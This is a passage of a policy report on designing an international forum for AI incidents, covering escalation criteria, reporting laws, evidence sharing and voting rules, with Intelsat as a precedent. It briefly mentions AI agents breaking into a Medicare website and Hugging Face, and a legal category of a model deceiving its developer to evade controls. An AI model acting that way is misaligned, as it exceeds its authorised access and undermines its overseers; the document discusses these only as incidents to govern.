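Under a two-step rule, any member could request technical talks, but ministers would join only if several members asked. In the first step, specialists from the affected country would question specialists from the host government and, if possible, from the developer. The United States could not vote to block these talks, and it would have less reason to avoid them because a closed meeting of engineers involves no public accusation. For the same reason, a government looking for propaganda would gain little. It could still use the questions to look for weaknesses in American models, so the rules would have to limit them to the incident.

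A threshold of five signatures for the second step would probably have let Russia convene ministers in 2022, since eight other states supported its questions or its right to ask them. A threshold of ten might have stopped it, but ten signatures would be much harder for a small victim to collect. If the secretariat could also refer a case to ministers, a victim without allies would have another way to reach them.

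The two-step rule lets the dominant state stall a case at the technical level by promising more analysis. A deadline would limit this, especially if the secretariat could refer the case once the deadline had passed. The first request should also require the host state to make the developer preserve its logs.

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a similar order. If an incident plausibly has a foreign connection, governments should use a prearranged technical channel before they publicly blame anyone. Chatham House, a London policy institute, also warns that improvising entirely would probably take too long in an AI crisis. It recommends preparing tools for particular situations and using existing channels between technical experts and policymakers.

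In the Medicare case the first step would probably have been enough, since most of what Australia wanted from OpenAI came out in a technical briefing.

### When is an incident serious enough?

Without an escalation threshold, every request would begin with an argument about whether the incident qualified. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for one. Its eight criteria were built from 27 possible dimensions, drawn from AI law and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor works through the criteria in order until the incident falls into one of three categories. "Escalate" means the incident needs an international response, "alert" means other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

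| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was an AI system a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | The proposal excludes no field |
| 3 | Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? | If so, escalate |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | Has any type of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
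| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or does stopping its spread require action abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 7 | Is some of the harm irreversible, with consequences for other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could recur in other systems? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

The three immediate triggers apply before anyone has confirmed harm. The first is expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a dangerous model's weights, the numerical parameters that allow someone to run it, unless someone has confirmed that the thief's copy is contained. The third is when a developer no longer has a confirmed way to intervene in a system or shut it down. These cases leave little time to act, and the damage could be permanent. The developer may also know about the danger without seeing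 the harm, which is all the victims see.

Criterion 4 covers incidents that look minor individually. An assessor looks for a related case within about 30 days if both involve the same technical component, such as a model or dataset. The window is about 60 days if different systems share a type of use or user, and about 90 days if different models develop the same harmful behaviour. These windows are fairly short compared with the EU's rules for banks, which add up related computer failures over six months. A company can check for shared technical components by itself, but according to Gomez and colleagues, the other two checks require a central body with data from several companies.

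A near miss counts only if the harm would have reached level 4 or 5 had nobody averted it, and if the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries. Even then, it leads only to an alert. That seems sensible for a consultation body, because governments will be more willing to describe a near miss if doing so does not summon ministers.

### What happened in the tests

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to variations on them. The result was "escalate" for five of the incidents, "alert" for two and "discard" for three.

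The simplest case to classify was a spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. It reached level 4 on the severity scale and escalated. In another case, security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The company secured the database within hours. This near miss led to an alert, but it would have escalated if thieves had used the tokens to move money.

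An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, was discarded because no public evidence showed that AI had helped. In a variation where an AI system was confirmed to have helped produce the ricin, the case escalated at once. The investigators and OpenAI held the records that could settle whether AI had helped in the original case. A threshold can therefore be clear and still depend on evidence that the assessor cannot get.

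The criteria worked less well for harm that builds up gradually. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Even taken together, the images did not reach level 4, because the scale suits deaths and financial losses better than loss of dignity. The case escalated only because the harm had crossed borders and regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations. Psychological harm to chatbot users is continuous, so it would trigger a constant alert. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring the normal level of such harms and escalating only when they rise abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

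The time windows also failed in one case, where investigators linked several Russian influence operations months or years after they took place. The windows had long closed by then, and the criteria provide no way to reopen them.

These tests are better evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply than of whether they give the right answers, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Criterion 2 excludes no field, but the team discarded a military targeting case, saying that military uses were excluded. Psychological harm reaches level 4 in the results table but not in the discussion. The team worried mainly about missing serious incidents, but criterion 6, read literally, would escalate even trivial harm once it had occurred in two countries.

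The Medicare breach would be a good eleventh case. Alone, it did limited harm in one country, and OpenAI could still shut the agent down, so under the criteria it would probably be discarded or at most lead to an alert. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks later, within the 30-day window. If the two break-ins had the same technical cause, they would count together as harm in both Australia and the United States, and the case would escalate. In August 2026 only OpenAI knew enough to make that connection.

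### Events or capabilities?

The Finnish-Norwegian call relies on capability thresholds instead of incidents. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that interest in such thresholds has grown since the Seoul summit of 2024. The great advantage of capability thresholds is that governments could discuss a model that can design a pathogen while the developer can still delay its release, whereas an event-based trigger would make them wait until someone had used it.

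Using a capability threshold to trigger meetings puts smaller members at a disadvantage, because a capability leaves no trace in their own countries. An incident often leaves evidence with its victims, so another state has some chance of discovering it without the host's help. The developer also decides how hard to push the model in tests, which gives it a lot of influence over when the model crosses the threshold. Gomez and colleagues consider triggers based on evaluations unreliable and want continuous monitoring for patterns as well. Rival developers also tend to reach the same capability within months of each other, and meetings would soon become routine if one were called each time.

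An AI body could use both. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on closed discussions among experts, treats them as complementary, with red lines defining which risks are unacceptable and incident monitoring supplying the evidence to refine and enforce those lines. The trigger for stolen weights already combines the two. The theft is an event, but it counts only if the model is dangerous, which can be known only if someone tested the model beforehand.

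### What developers must report

States can apply an agreed threshold only to incidents they hear about. The European Union, California and, from 1 January 2027, New York impose the main legal duties on frontier developers.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report goes to | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
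| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Route to foreign governments | Permitted, under a confidentiality arrangement | None in the law | None apparent |

The European code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

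California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer whose weights are stolen may never find out what the thief did with them. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

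California's definition probably would not have covered the Medicare breach, because nobody was injured and the agent got past a website's barriers but, as far as anyone has reported, not OpenAI's own controls.

The EU's AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement. Australia could therefore negotiate for access but not demand it. California's office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not list foreign governments as recipients. Neither American law seems to forbid a developer from telling a foreign victim directly.

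### Where a report can stop

Suppose an American company's agent causes damage in another country. The company first has to notice. In the Medicare case, OpenAI noticed only because it was investigating another breach.

The company then has to decide that the incident is worth reporting. OpenAI closed the account of a ChatGPT user in British Columbia over violent activity, but it did not alert the police because the case fell below its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a school shooting. A company may apply such a threshold in good faith and still get it wrong, and at this stage nobody outside the company can correct the mistake.

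If a law requires a report, the report may go to a state office in Sacramento or Albany. California's office can inform the federal government but does not have to. A federal official who receives the report must recognise that it concerns another country and find out who is authorised to tell that country. The process can stop there because the material is classified, because agencies disagree, or because the administration is negotiating a trade deal. No general rule requires the United States to pass the warning on.

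Finally, the receiving government has to get the warning to someone who understands it, which took Australia about nine days.

A direct report from the developer to every affected country would skip the steps in Sacramento and Washington, but the American government would probably resist losing control of the information. Developers might also object, because they would have to trust dozens of governments to protect the details. Direct reports would not shorten the first two steps, which caused most of the delay in the Medicare warning.

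### Why states withhold evidence that would help them

A government may withhold evidence even when it wants others to know the truth. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, calls this a disclosure dilemma. Revealing the evidence can expose a rule-breaker or clear the state's own name, but others may use it to adapt in harmful ways. A target that learns its call was intercepted will change how it communicates, and a business rival can exploit a company's cost figures. There is no dilemma if the others already have the information or cannot adapt to it.

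Governments sometimes withhold evidence even when sharing it might help them or others. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidising its aircraft industry, the Canadian government held back company information that might have helped its defence. In 1978, the United States kept quiet about signs that Pakistan had misled it over a secret nuclear programme, although officials recognised that publicity would help other countries respond. Such caution can be reasonable. After the Cuban missile crisis, the CIA concluded that public disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

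Carnegie and Carson's solution is an organisation that can receive sensitive material, act on it and keep it from spreading. They argue that international organisations should handle secrets more like a bank vault, whereas scholars usually expect these organisations to distribute information.

According to a review of *Secrets in Global Governance* (2021), the book draws on interviews and on data about how 106 organisations handle sensitive material. The clearest test concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) report that after the IAEA, the UN's nuclear body, got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their theory predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because the Cold War ended and the IAEA gained stronger inspection rights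 around the same time.

The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia is a more ambiguous example. At first the US government refused to share what it knew about leaders' links to the atrocities. The American and British governments handed over more in spring 1999, shortly before the tribunal announced its indictment of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. By then they were at war with him over Kosovo. Better protection for the information may have made sharing safer, but the two governments also had a much stronger motive to share.

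For an AI body, the host state's motive to withhold evidence may be the larger problem. In most of these cases a state held evidence against somebody else, but after an incident at an American developer, the US government would be disclosing the failures of a company it wants to protect. A vault would keep the technical details from attackers and Chinese laboratories, but it would not remove the company's commercial reasons for silence. It would help most when the facts favour the host state or when the host needs help to contain the damage.

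### Checking what the dominant state says

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that secrecy also disadvantages the other members. The informed state decides what evidence to submit confidentially and when, and can choose evidence that suits its interests. Members without their own sources then have to trust both that state and the few people who have seen the material.

The IAEA's handling of American intelligence offers one encouraging example and one cautionary one. At a closed meeting in February 1993, its board of 35 governments saw American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board then demanded an inspection. Ten years later, the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff found that the documents were forged, and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security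 Council on 7 March 2003. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later. The staff's finding gave every council member an independent reason to doubt the American account, but it could not restrain a state that had already decided to act.

An AI body could likewise appoint independent assessors to examine a developer's logs confidentially and tell members whether the host state's summary was accurate. Outsiders often cannot judge this now. For example, Anthropic built the model used in the spying campaign, detected the misuse, investigated it and published the findings. Gomez and colleagues point out that external researchers could not verify Anthropic's main claims.

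The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons offers a model for the reports. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Britain asked the organisation to check which nerve agent was involved. Its team took its own samples and sent them to laboratories the organisation had approved in advance. The report confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not identify who had made it. The public got a summary, while all members could read the full confidential report, so smaller members received the same findings as Britain's closest allies.

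Logs are harder to sample than soil or blood because the developer usually holds them. In the Skripal case, the victim state controlled the site and invited the team in. After an AI incident, assessors could still choose their own search terms, have the developer run them under supervision, and compare the results with the victim's logs. This would detect false summaries more reliably than missing records.

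Their independence would also need protection, because a host state that issues the security clearances can exclude anyone it finds inconvenient. A standing list of people cleared before any incident would help if the host could object to a few names but not pick the team. Access would still be voluntary, which is also a weakness for Britain's AI institute.

Some secrets need protection only for a short time. Describing a security hole is dangerous until the company has closed it, but explaining why a warning came late seldom is. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that officials justify secrecy by naming a specific risk, and that someone review the decision later. A fixed date for that review would help smaller members, because the host state would write its first summary knowing that others would eventually compare it with the evidence.

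## Which membership and voting rules limit control without driving the dominant state out?

The members of a consultation body can decide its agenda, findings, public statements and requests for information by consensus, simple majority, two-thirds majority or weighted voting, and they can use a different rule for each. A dominant state will mind some of these decisions more than others. An agenda item takes up an afternoon, but a finding that an American company's system caused harm could be cited in a lawsuit.

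### Different rules for different matters

Under consensus, a proposal passes if nobody objects. Every member formally has the same veto, but a small state that objects alone has to withstand more pressure than a large one. Consensus also favours any state that benefits from the lack of a finding, as when the biological weapons meetings of 1997 and 2022 ended without one. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) decide nearly everything by consensus. Russia could therefore block Estonia from taking the chair in 2024, and for several years the members could not agree on an annual budget.

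In the UN Security Council, nine of the 15 members can adopt an agenda, and no veto applies. On 31 January 2022 Russia tried to stop a public meeting about its troops near Ukraine. Only China voted with it, ten members voted to go ahead, and the meeting took place. An AI body could make this easier by putting any member's item on the agenda unless a majority voted to remove it. The victim could then raise an incident without first gathering votes, and the host state would need a majority to remove it.

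Findings are harder to settle by vote, because a majority can be wrong about a technical question. In June 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let its staff say who was responsible for a chemical attack, as well as whether one had happened. Russia opposed the change and could have blocked it under a consensus rule, but the decision needed only two-thirds of those voting. Members of an AI body could likewise vote once, in advance, to let technical staff publish findings under their own name, so that a state could dispute a finding but not block its publication.

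Public statements can go out in the names of the governments that support them, so one government's refusal doesn't stop the others from speaking. If Thompson is right that approval from varied states is informative, a missing signature is informative too. A request for information needs the least support, since the host state can still refuse to answer.

### How much power does a vote carry?

Weighted voting allocates votes by a measure such as financial contribution or use. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 percent, so it can block them alone. Members raised the threshold from 80 percent in the 1970s as the American share declined, which preserved the veto.

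A member's share of the votes can therefore be a poor guide to its influence. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, made this point in 1965 about the county board of Nassau, New York. Its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them, so the member with 21 votes never affected a result.

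The Banzhaf index measures how often each member's vote is decisive, meaning that a proposal passes with it and fails without it. To calculate the index, one counts all the combinations of the other members' votes in which a member's vote is decisive, then divides that count by the sum of all members' counts.

Suppose one large state has 36 of 90 votes, or 40 percent, and nine small states have 6 each. A simple majority requires 46 votes, so the large state needs two partners to win, and the small states need eight of their nine members to win without it. A two-thirds majority requires 60. The large state then needs four partners, but the small states cannot win without it because they have only 54 votes.

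The nine small states can vote in 512 different ways:

| Small states voting yes | Number of combinations | Large state decisive under simple majority? | Under two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 | No | No |
| 2 or 3 | 120 | Yes | No |
| 4 to 7 | 372 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 or 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Decisive cases | | 492 | 382 |

Under a simple majority, a small state is decisive in only two situations: when the large state and exactly one other small state vote yes, or when seven other small states vote yes and the large state votes no. Each can happen in 8 ways, so each small state is decisive in 16 cases and all nine together in 144. The large state is decisive in 492 cases, which gives it 492 out of 636, or about 77 percent, of the voting power.

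Under a two-thirds rule, a small state is decisive when the large state and exactly three of the other eight small states vote yes. There are 56 such cases for each small state and 504 for all nine. The large state's share of decisive cases is now 382 out of 886, or about 43 percent.

The two-thirds rule nearly halves the large state's index score but not its control, because the index combines the power to pass a measure with the power to block one. The large state loses some of its power to pass measures but gains full power to block them, since nothing passes without its vote. After an incident at one of its own companies, a host state will mostly want no action taken, so it will value the power to block more.

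The result also depends on the index. The Shapley–Shubik index, which produced the Security Council figures that Kuziemko and Werker cite, measures how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join in random order. It gives the large state 60 percent of the power under both rules. For the Security Council itself, the Banzhaf index puts a temporary member's power at about 1.7 percent, roughly nine times the Shapley–Shubik figure, though neither figure measures influence in practice.

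Both indices treat members as if they voted independently, but governments have allies. If just two small states always vote with the large one, the three have 48 votes, enough to win any decision made by simple majority. The indices also don't measure who drafts the text, who has seen the logs or what a member risks by voting no.

### Voting on one's own case

Many legal systems bar people from judging their own case, and some international bodies apply the same principle to states. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, though permanent members have seldom done so in recent decades. In 1992 the forerunner of the OSCE adopted "consensus minus one", which let members take political steps without the consent of a state that had clearly and grossly violated its commitments. They used the rule that July to suspend Yugoslavia.

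The effect of barring a state from voting depends on whether its votes still count toward the total. If the large state in the example cannot vote and its 36 votes drop out of the total, 54 remain, so five small states make a majority and six make two-thirds. If the total stays at 90, a majority takes eight of the nine small states and two-thirds is impossible, so the large state in effect keeps its veto over decisions that need two-thirds.

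AI incidents also make it harder to decide which states are parties to a case. A company in California might run an agent on servers in Ireland for a customer in Brazil, and the agent might break into a website in Australia. The founders could bar only the developer's host state from voting, or also the victim's state, as the Rio Treaty does for disputes between American states. Either way, the United States would lose its vote in most cases, so American officials would see the rule as aimed at them even though it applied equally to every member. They would mind it less if it covered only votes on information requests and technical findings, and they could still vote on public statements and general rules.

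### What Washington gave up in Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. It is a rare case in which the dominant member of a standing board gave up much of its voting power and stayed. Intelsat's board had far more to decide than a consultation body would, because Intelsat owned equipment and spent money.

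The United States could probably have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study from a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI, argues that Washington wanted partners to help it compete with the Soviet Union. Sharing the system with poorer countries would be a propaganda victory, and the United States needed foreign governments' permission for ground stations on their territory anyway.

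The founders signed an interim agreement in 1964. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the American share of the votes as 61.0 percent. (Forethought gives 60.1, apparently by mistake.) Britain had 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each. The shares reflected expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic.

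Members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough on ordinary matters, so the United States could decide those alone. For 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, a proposal needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States therefore needed some allied support on these matters, while the other members, with 39 votes in all, could pass nothing without the United States.

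On some of these matters, the margin fell to 8.5 votes after 60 days without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so, as Forethought points out, the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them permanently. Britain's support alone would have left the Americans a tenth of a vote short. New members diluted everyone's share, but the agreement limited how many votes they could bring, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent.

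The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private American company, both cast the American votes and managed the network. This would have given the United States control of the information too, but COMSAT had to give any single representative whatever he needed to do his job, with no vote required. That clause would be worth copying for AI incidents, though a foreign developer has less reason to obey it than a manager working under contract to the board.

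The permanent agreement of 1971, which took effect in 1973, capped each governor on the board at 40 percent of the votes and divided any excess equally among the other governors, according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981). A proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had.

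The second route removed the American veto but kept the extra votes. The United States now needed three other governors to join it in blocking a proposal. In the ten-member example, any seven members could pass a proposal. The large state would be decisive in 336 cases and each small state in 84, so the large state's share of the power would fall from 43 percent to 31 percent.

INTELSAT also gave governments an assembly in which each had one vote. In *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a memorandum written before the negotiations, the White House's Office of Telecommunications Management recalled that the assembly had been an American idea, meant to give small members "some sense of participation", rather like a shareholders' meeting. The office warned that an assembly of governments might become too powerful and make decisions that harmed the largest users, above all the United States. The final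 treaty limited the assembly mostly to general policy and recommendations and left decisions about the network to the board.

### Why Washington accepted the cap

The 1964 Intelsat agreement required a later conference to renegotiate the arrangements and make them permanent. Forethought interprets this as a concession the United States made to get favourable terms quickly. The early decisions mattered most to the Americans, who wanted a type of satellite that could serve poor countries cheaply. By the time the conference opened in 1969, the network covered every inhabited continent.

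The other members had also become harder to resist. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled for the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had grown from 11 countries to about 69 by then, and that the other members were keener to make it a properly international organisation.

The United States also had leverage outside the voting rules, because no other member could launch a communications satellite without American rockets. The Office of Telecommunications Management wanted to refuse launches for any system that did not fit Intelsat's aims, and advised against promising a launch even to Canada before the conference. A later paper in the US State Department's historical records set out a similar position for European regional satellites. Anyone who wanted a separate system would have to persuade two-thirds of the assembly that it would do Intelsat no serious economic harm, and without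 that majority the finding would count as negative. The United States, which had earlier feared being outvoted in the assembly, now meant to use the assembly's two-thirds threshold to block other members' systems.

The 1971 agreement also kept COMSAT on as manager at first, under a six-year contract. A secretary general could watch its major contract negotiations but not take part in them, and he had no authority to supervise the company.

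The United States therefore lost less from the cap than the fall in its vote share from 61 to 40 percent suggests. Intelsat is fair evidence that a dominant state will accept fewer votes once it has won the decisions it cares about most and still controls something the others need, but weaker evidence that having fewer votes restrained the United States.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought proposed the early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A few allies would sign an interim agreement, with weighted votes and supermajorities for important decisions. Forethought's later *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives a more detailed version, in which the United States would hold 52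 percent of the votes. This plan aims to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

Forethought acknowledges that advanced AI differs from satellites in several ways. It has more important military uses, so the United States would be less willing to share it, and governments have played a much smaller role in developing it than they did in developing space technology. But the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips and the machines that make them, so its allies have more bargaining power than they did in 1964.

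A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology spreading from a project with many members, and that this alone could defeat the idea. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) prefers to leave development to companies and suggests opening their shares to investors worldwide, within rules that a government sets. He argues that this would be more practical than copying Intelsat, especially if time is short, though he does not claim to be very confident in it. Foreign shareholders might learn more about a company than foreign governments do now, but they would also share its interest in keeping accidents quiet.

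An incident forum would be a much smaller undertaking than either proposal, and most of these objections would not apply to it. The problem would be how to weight votes. Intelsat's members paid for the satellites and used them, so it made sense for the largest user to have the most votes, and that user had good reason to want the network to work. If an incident forum gave votes according to AI capacity, the state with the most developers to protect would have the most votes on whether to question them. Weighting votes by financial contribution would avoid this, but the richest member could then buy control, because the forum would cost little to run.

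The idea of an interim agreement applies more easily to AI. States could accept terms that suit Washington now and set a fixed date to renegotiate them. However, Forethought notes that the Americans of 1964 expected their lead to shrink. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow would have no reason to promise future concessions.

### Small or universal, with or without China

AI bodies already differ in whom they admit. Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also sorted their 15 institutions and instruments by entry rules. Four, including the network of AI institutes, screen members by shared values, and China belongs to none of them. Another four are open to any state, two of them Chinese initiatives and two from the United Nations. The rest are regional or are clubs of various kinds.

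A universal forum would include every state that an AI incident could harm, and it would be hard to dismiss as an American or Chinese project. If each state had one vote, the United States would hold about half a percent of the total. A host state would share less in this forum than in any other, because anything it told 193 governments would soon be public.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise for the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. A core group would deal with advanced AI and set its own agenda, while a broader group of countries would discuss how the technology could serve the public. Their criteria for the core group include a country's AI capabilities and its jurisdiction over leading developers. Their provisional list of 16 members includes the United States, China, India and the European Union.

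Those criteria suit a forum on developing AI better than one on incidents. Australia is on the list, but Barbados and Kenya are not, and an AI agent can break into their government websites just as easily. A small incident forum could admit any affected state to discuss its own case. The Security Council already does this for non-members, without giving them a vote. Intelsat included small states by letting any five from the same region share a governor, however little they had invested, up to a limit of five such seats. The United States had suggested something similar in 1968, which suggests that a dominant state gives up seats more readily than votes.

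Whether China joins would affect the balance more than the number of small members. Suppose a second state with 36 votes enters the example. The shares of voting power become:

| | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| One large state | Large state 77%, each small state 2.5% | Large state 43%, each small state 6.3% |
| Two large states | Each large state 22%, each small state 6.1% | Each large state 41%, each small state 2.0% |

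Under a simple majority, admitting China more than doubles each small state's power, because the two large states can oppose each other and leave the small ones to decide. Under a two-thirds rule, the small states lose most of the power they had before China joined. Either large state would need eight of the nine small ones to win without the other, so in practice the two must agree. Founders who invite China and also insist on a two-thirds rule, perhaps to reassure everybody, would give control of the forum to its two strongest members.

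The arithmetic again depends on the United States and China voting independently. They might often share an interest, since both host AI developers and neither wants foreigners reading its companies' logs. They could then vote together against everyone else.

Leaving China out would make it easier for the United States to share details with the other members. Forethought makes this argument for small groups of allies, where export controls are less of an obstacle. But the remaining members would have no second power to turn to, and no member could answer questions about a Chinese system. Beijing would also have a better case for its own organisation.

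### Chair, seat, staff and money

If procedural and substantive questions have different voting rules, someone has to decide which rule applies. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, procedural questions were decided by a simple majority of governors with one vote each, and substantive questions by weighted vote. The chair decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, unless two-thirds of the governors disagreed. In an AI incident body, a chair who could classify a request for logs as procedural would have more influence than many members have through their votes.

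Velasco and colleagues want hosting of the summits to rotate among regions, with countries in each region bidding for the role. The past, present and next hosts would work together, which would make it harder for one government to drop an awkward subject when its turn came. This arrangement would help little in an incident forum if the developer's home state held the chair when an incident occurred, so the rules would need to name a substitute chair for that case.

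A body's host country controls who can enter for its meetings. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. Intelsat had its headquarters in Washington, and its 1971 agreement required any country that hosted a meeting to admit all the members' representatives. Velasco and colleagues recommend neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend. An incident forum could hold most of its meetings by video, but the host country's courts could still demand its files unless that country granted the files immunity.

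COMSAT's contract shows that American influence over Intelsat's staff outlasted the American majority on its board. The interim agreement let members nominate technicians to help assess satellite designs, but COMSAT had to approve them. An AI body would likewise have to decide who may read a developer's logs. Velasco and colleagues favour a small core staff who stay from one summit to the next, with each host supplying the rest. They warn that housing a secretariat in an existing organisation can reduce trust, since China, for example, is not a member of the OECD.

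Funding can matter more than any voting rule. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine. The United States could not block the vote, but American law then required it to stop paying, and the agency lost 22 percent of its budget. The other members had to deal with the shortfall for years.

A consultation body could avoid this kind of dependence fairly cheaply. An office of 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year. If no member could pay more than a tenth of that, losing the largest member would leave a gap of at most $1 million, though its evidence would be much harder to replace.

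### Do tighter limits make exit more likely?

The claim is plausible, since each vote that a state might lose makes acting alone look better by comparison, as in the bargaining example.

The League of Nations is the clearest example of a powerful state leaving after being outvoted. In February 1933 its assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's claims in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against and, as a party to the dispute, could not block the report. Its delegates walked out, and its government announced its withdrawal from the League the following month. The report imposed no sanctions, so the finding alone was enough to make Japan leave. But Japan had already occupied Manchuria and did not intend to give it up, so any honest finding might have had the same effect.

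The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and UNESCO in 1984, complaining that other members had politicised them. It later rejoined both. These cases also fit the claim, but the rules had been much the same when the United States was content. The majority had changed, as newly independent states joined and voted differently.

States have also stayed in bodies after losing votes or formal control. The United States stayed in Intelsat after losing its majority and its veto, and was still there when the members privatised it in 2001. Russia remained in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons after the 2018 vote, and after failing to win re-election to its executive council in 2023. Loose rules do not guarantee that a state will stay either, as the American exit from the World Health Organization showed. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal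 from 66 more international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line by consensus, so American officials could have objected to any sentence in them.

A dominant state can also remain a member and obstruct the body's work. The World Trade Organization's members appoint its appeal judges by consensus, and from 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. The United States had objected to how the judges decided disputes, and the consensus rule let it stop appeals from being heard without giving up its membership. Keeping a veto in an AI forum to secure American participation could likewise let the United States stay and block every finding.

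These cases are not a proper test, because there are few dominant states and few exits, and founders usually write rules that the strongest member has already accepted. Limits that would have driven it out seldom make it into a treaty, or are in a treaty it never joins, as when the US Senate rejected the League of Nations. The cases suggest that formal limits matter less than whether a state keeps losing on subjects its voters care about, and whether it gets anything from the body that it would miss.

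A notice period is one limit that makes exit less likely, at least when the decision depends on who is in office. Members of the interim Intelsat could leave on three months' notice, provided they paid their share of contracts already signed. The World Health Organization's one-year notice period gave President Biden time to cancel the first American withdrawal in January 2021.

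## Which design suits an AI incident forum?

The rules on convening, evidence and voting affect one another, so complete designs are easier to compare than single rules. Four designs cover most of what governments have proposed: ministers on call with no staff, a standing board of national officials, a small permanent technical unit that can bring in ministers, and a US-China channel that briefs other governments afterwards.

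### The four designs

Keeping ministers on call takes less preparation than the other designs. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting with G20 ministers about AI safety on Friday 18 September 2026, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Most of the Australian ministers concerned heard about the Medicare breach the next day, so if Australia took part, its minister probably could not have raised the breach at the meeting.

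Canada also wants a more permanent body, which Solomon described as a "technology stability board". Prime Minister Mark Carney's model for it is the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. The new board would evaluate models before release, but the same officials could also discuss incidents. Nobody had launched it by late September. When journalists asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

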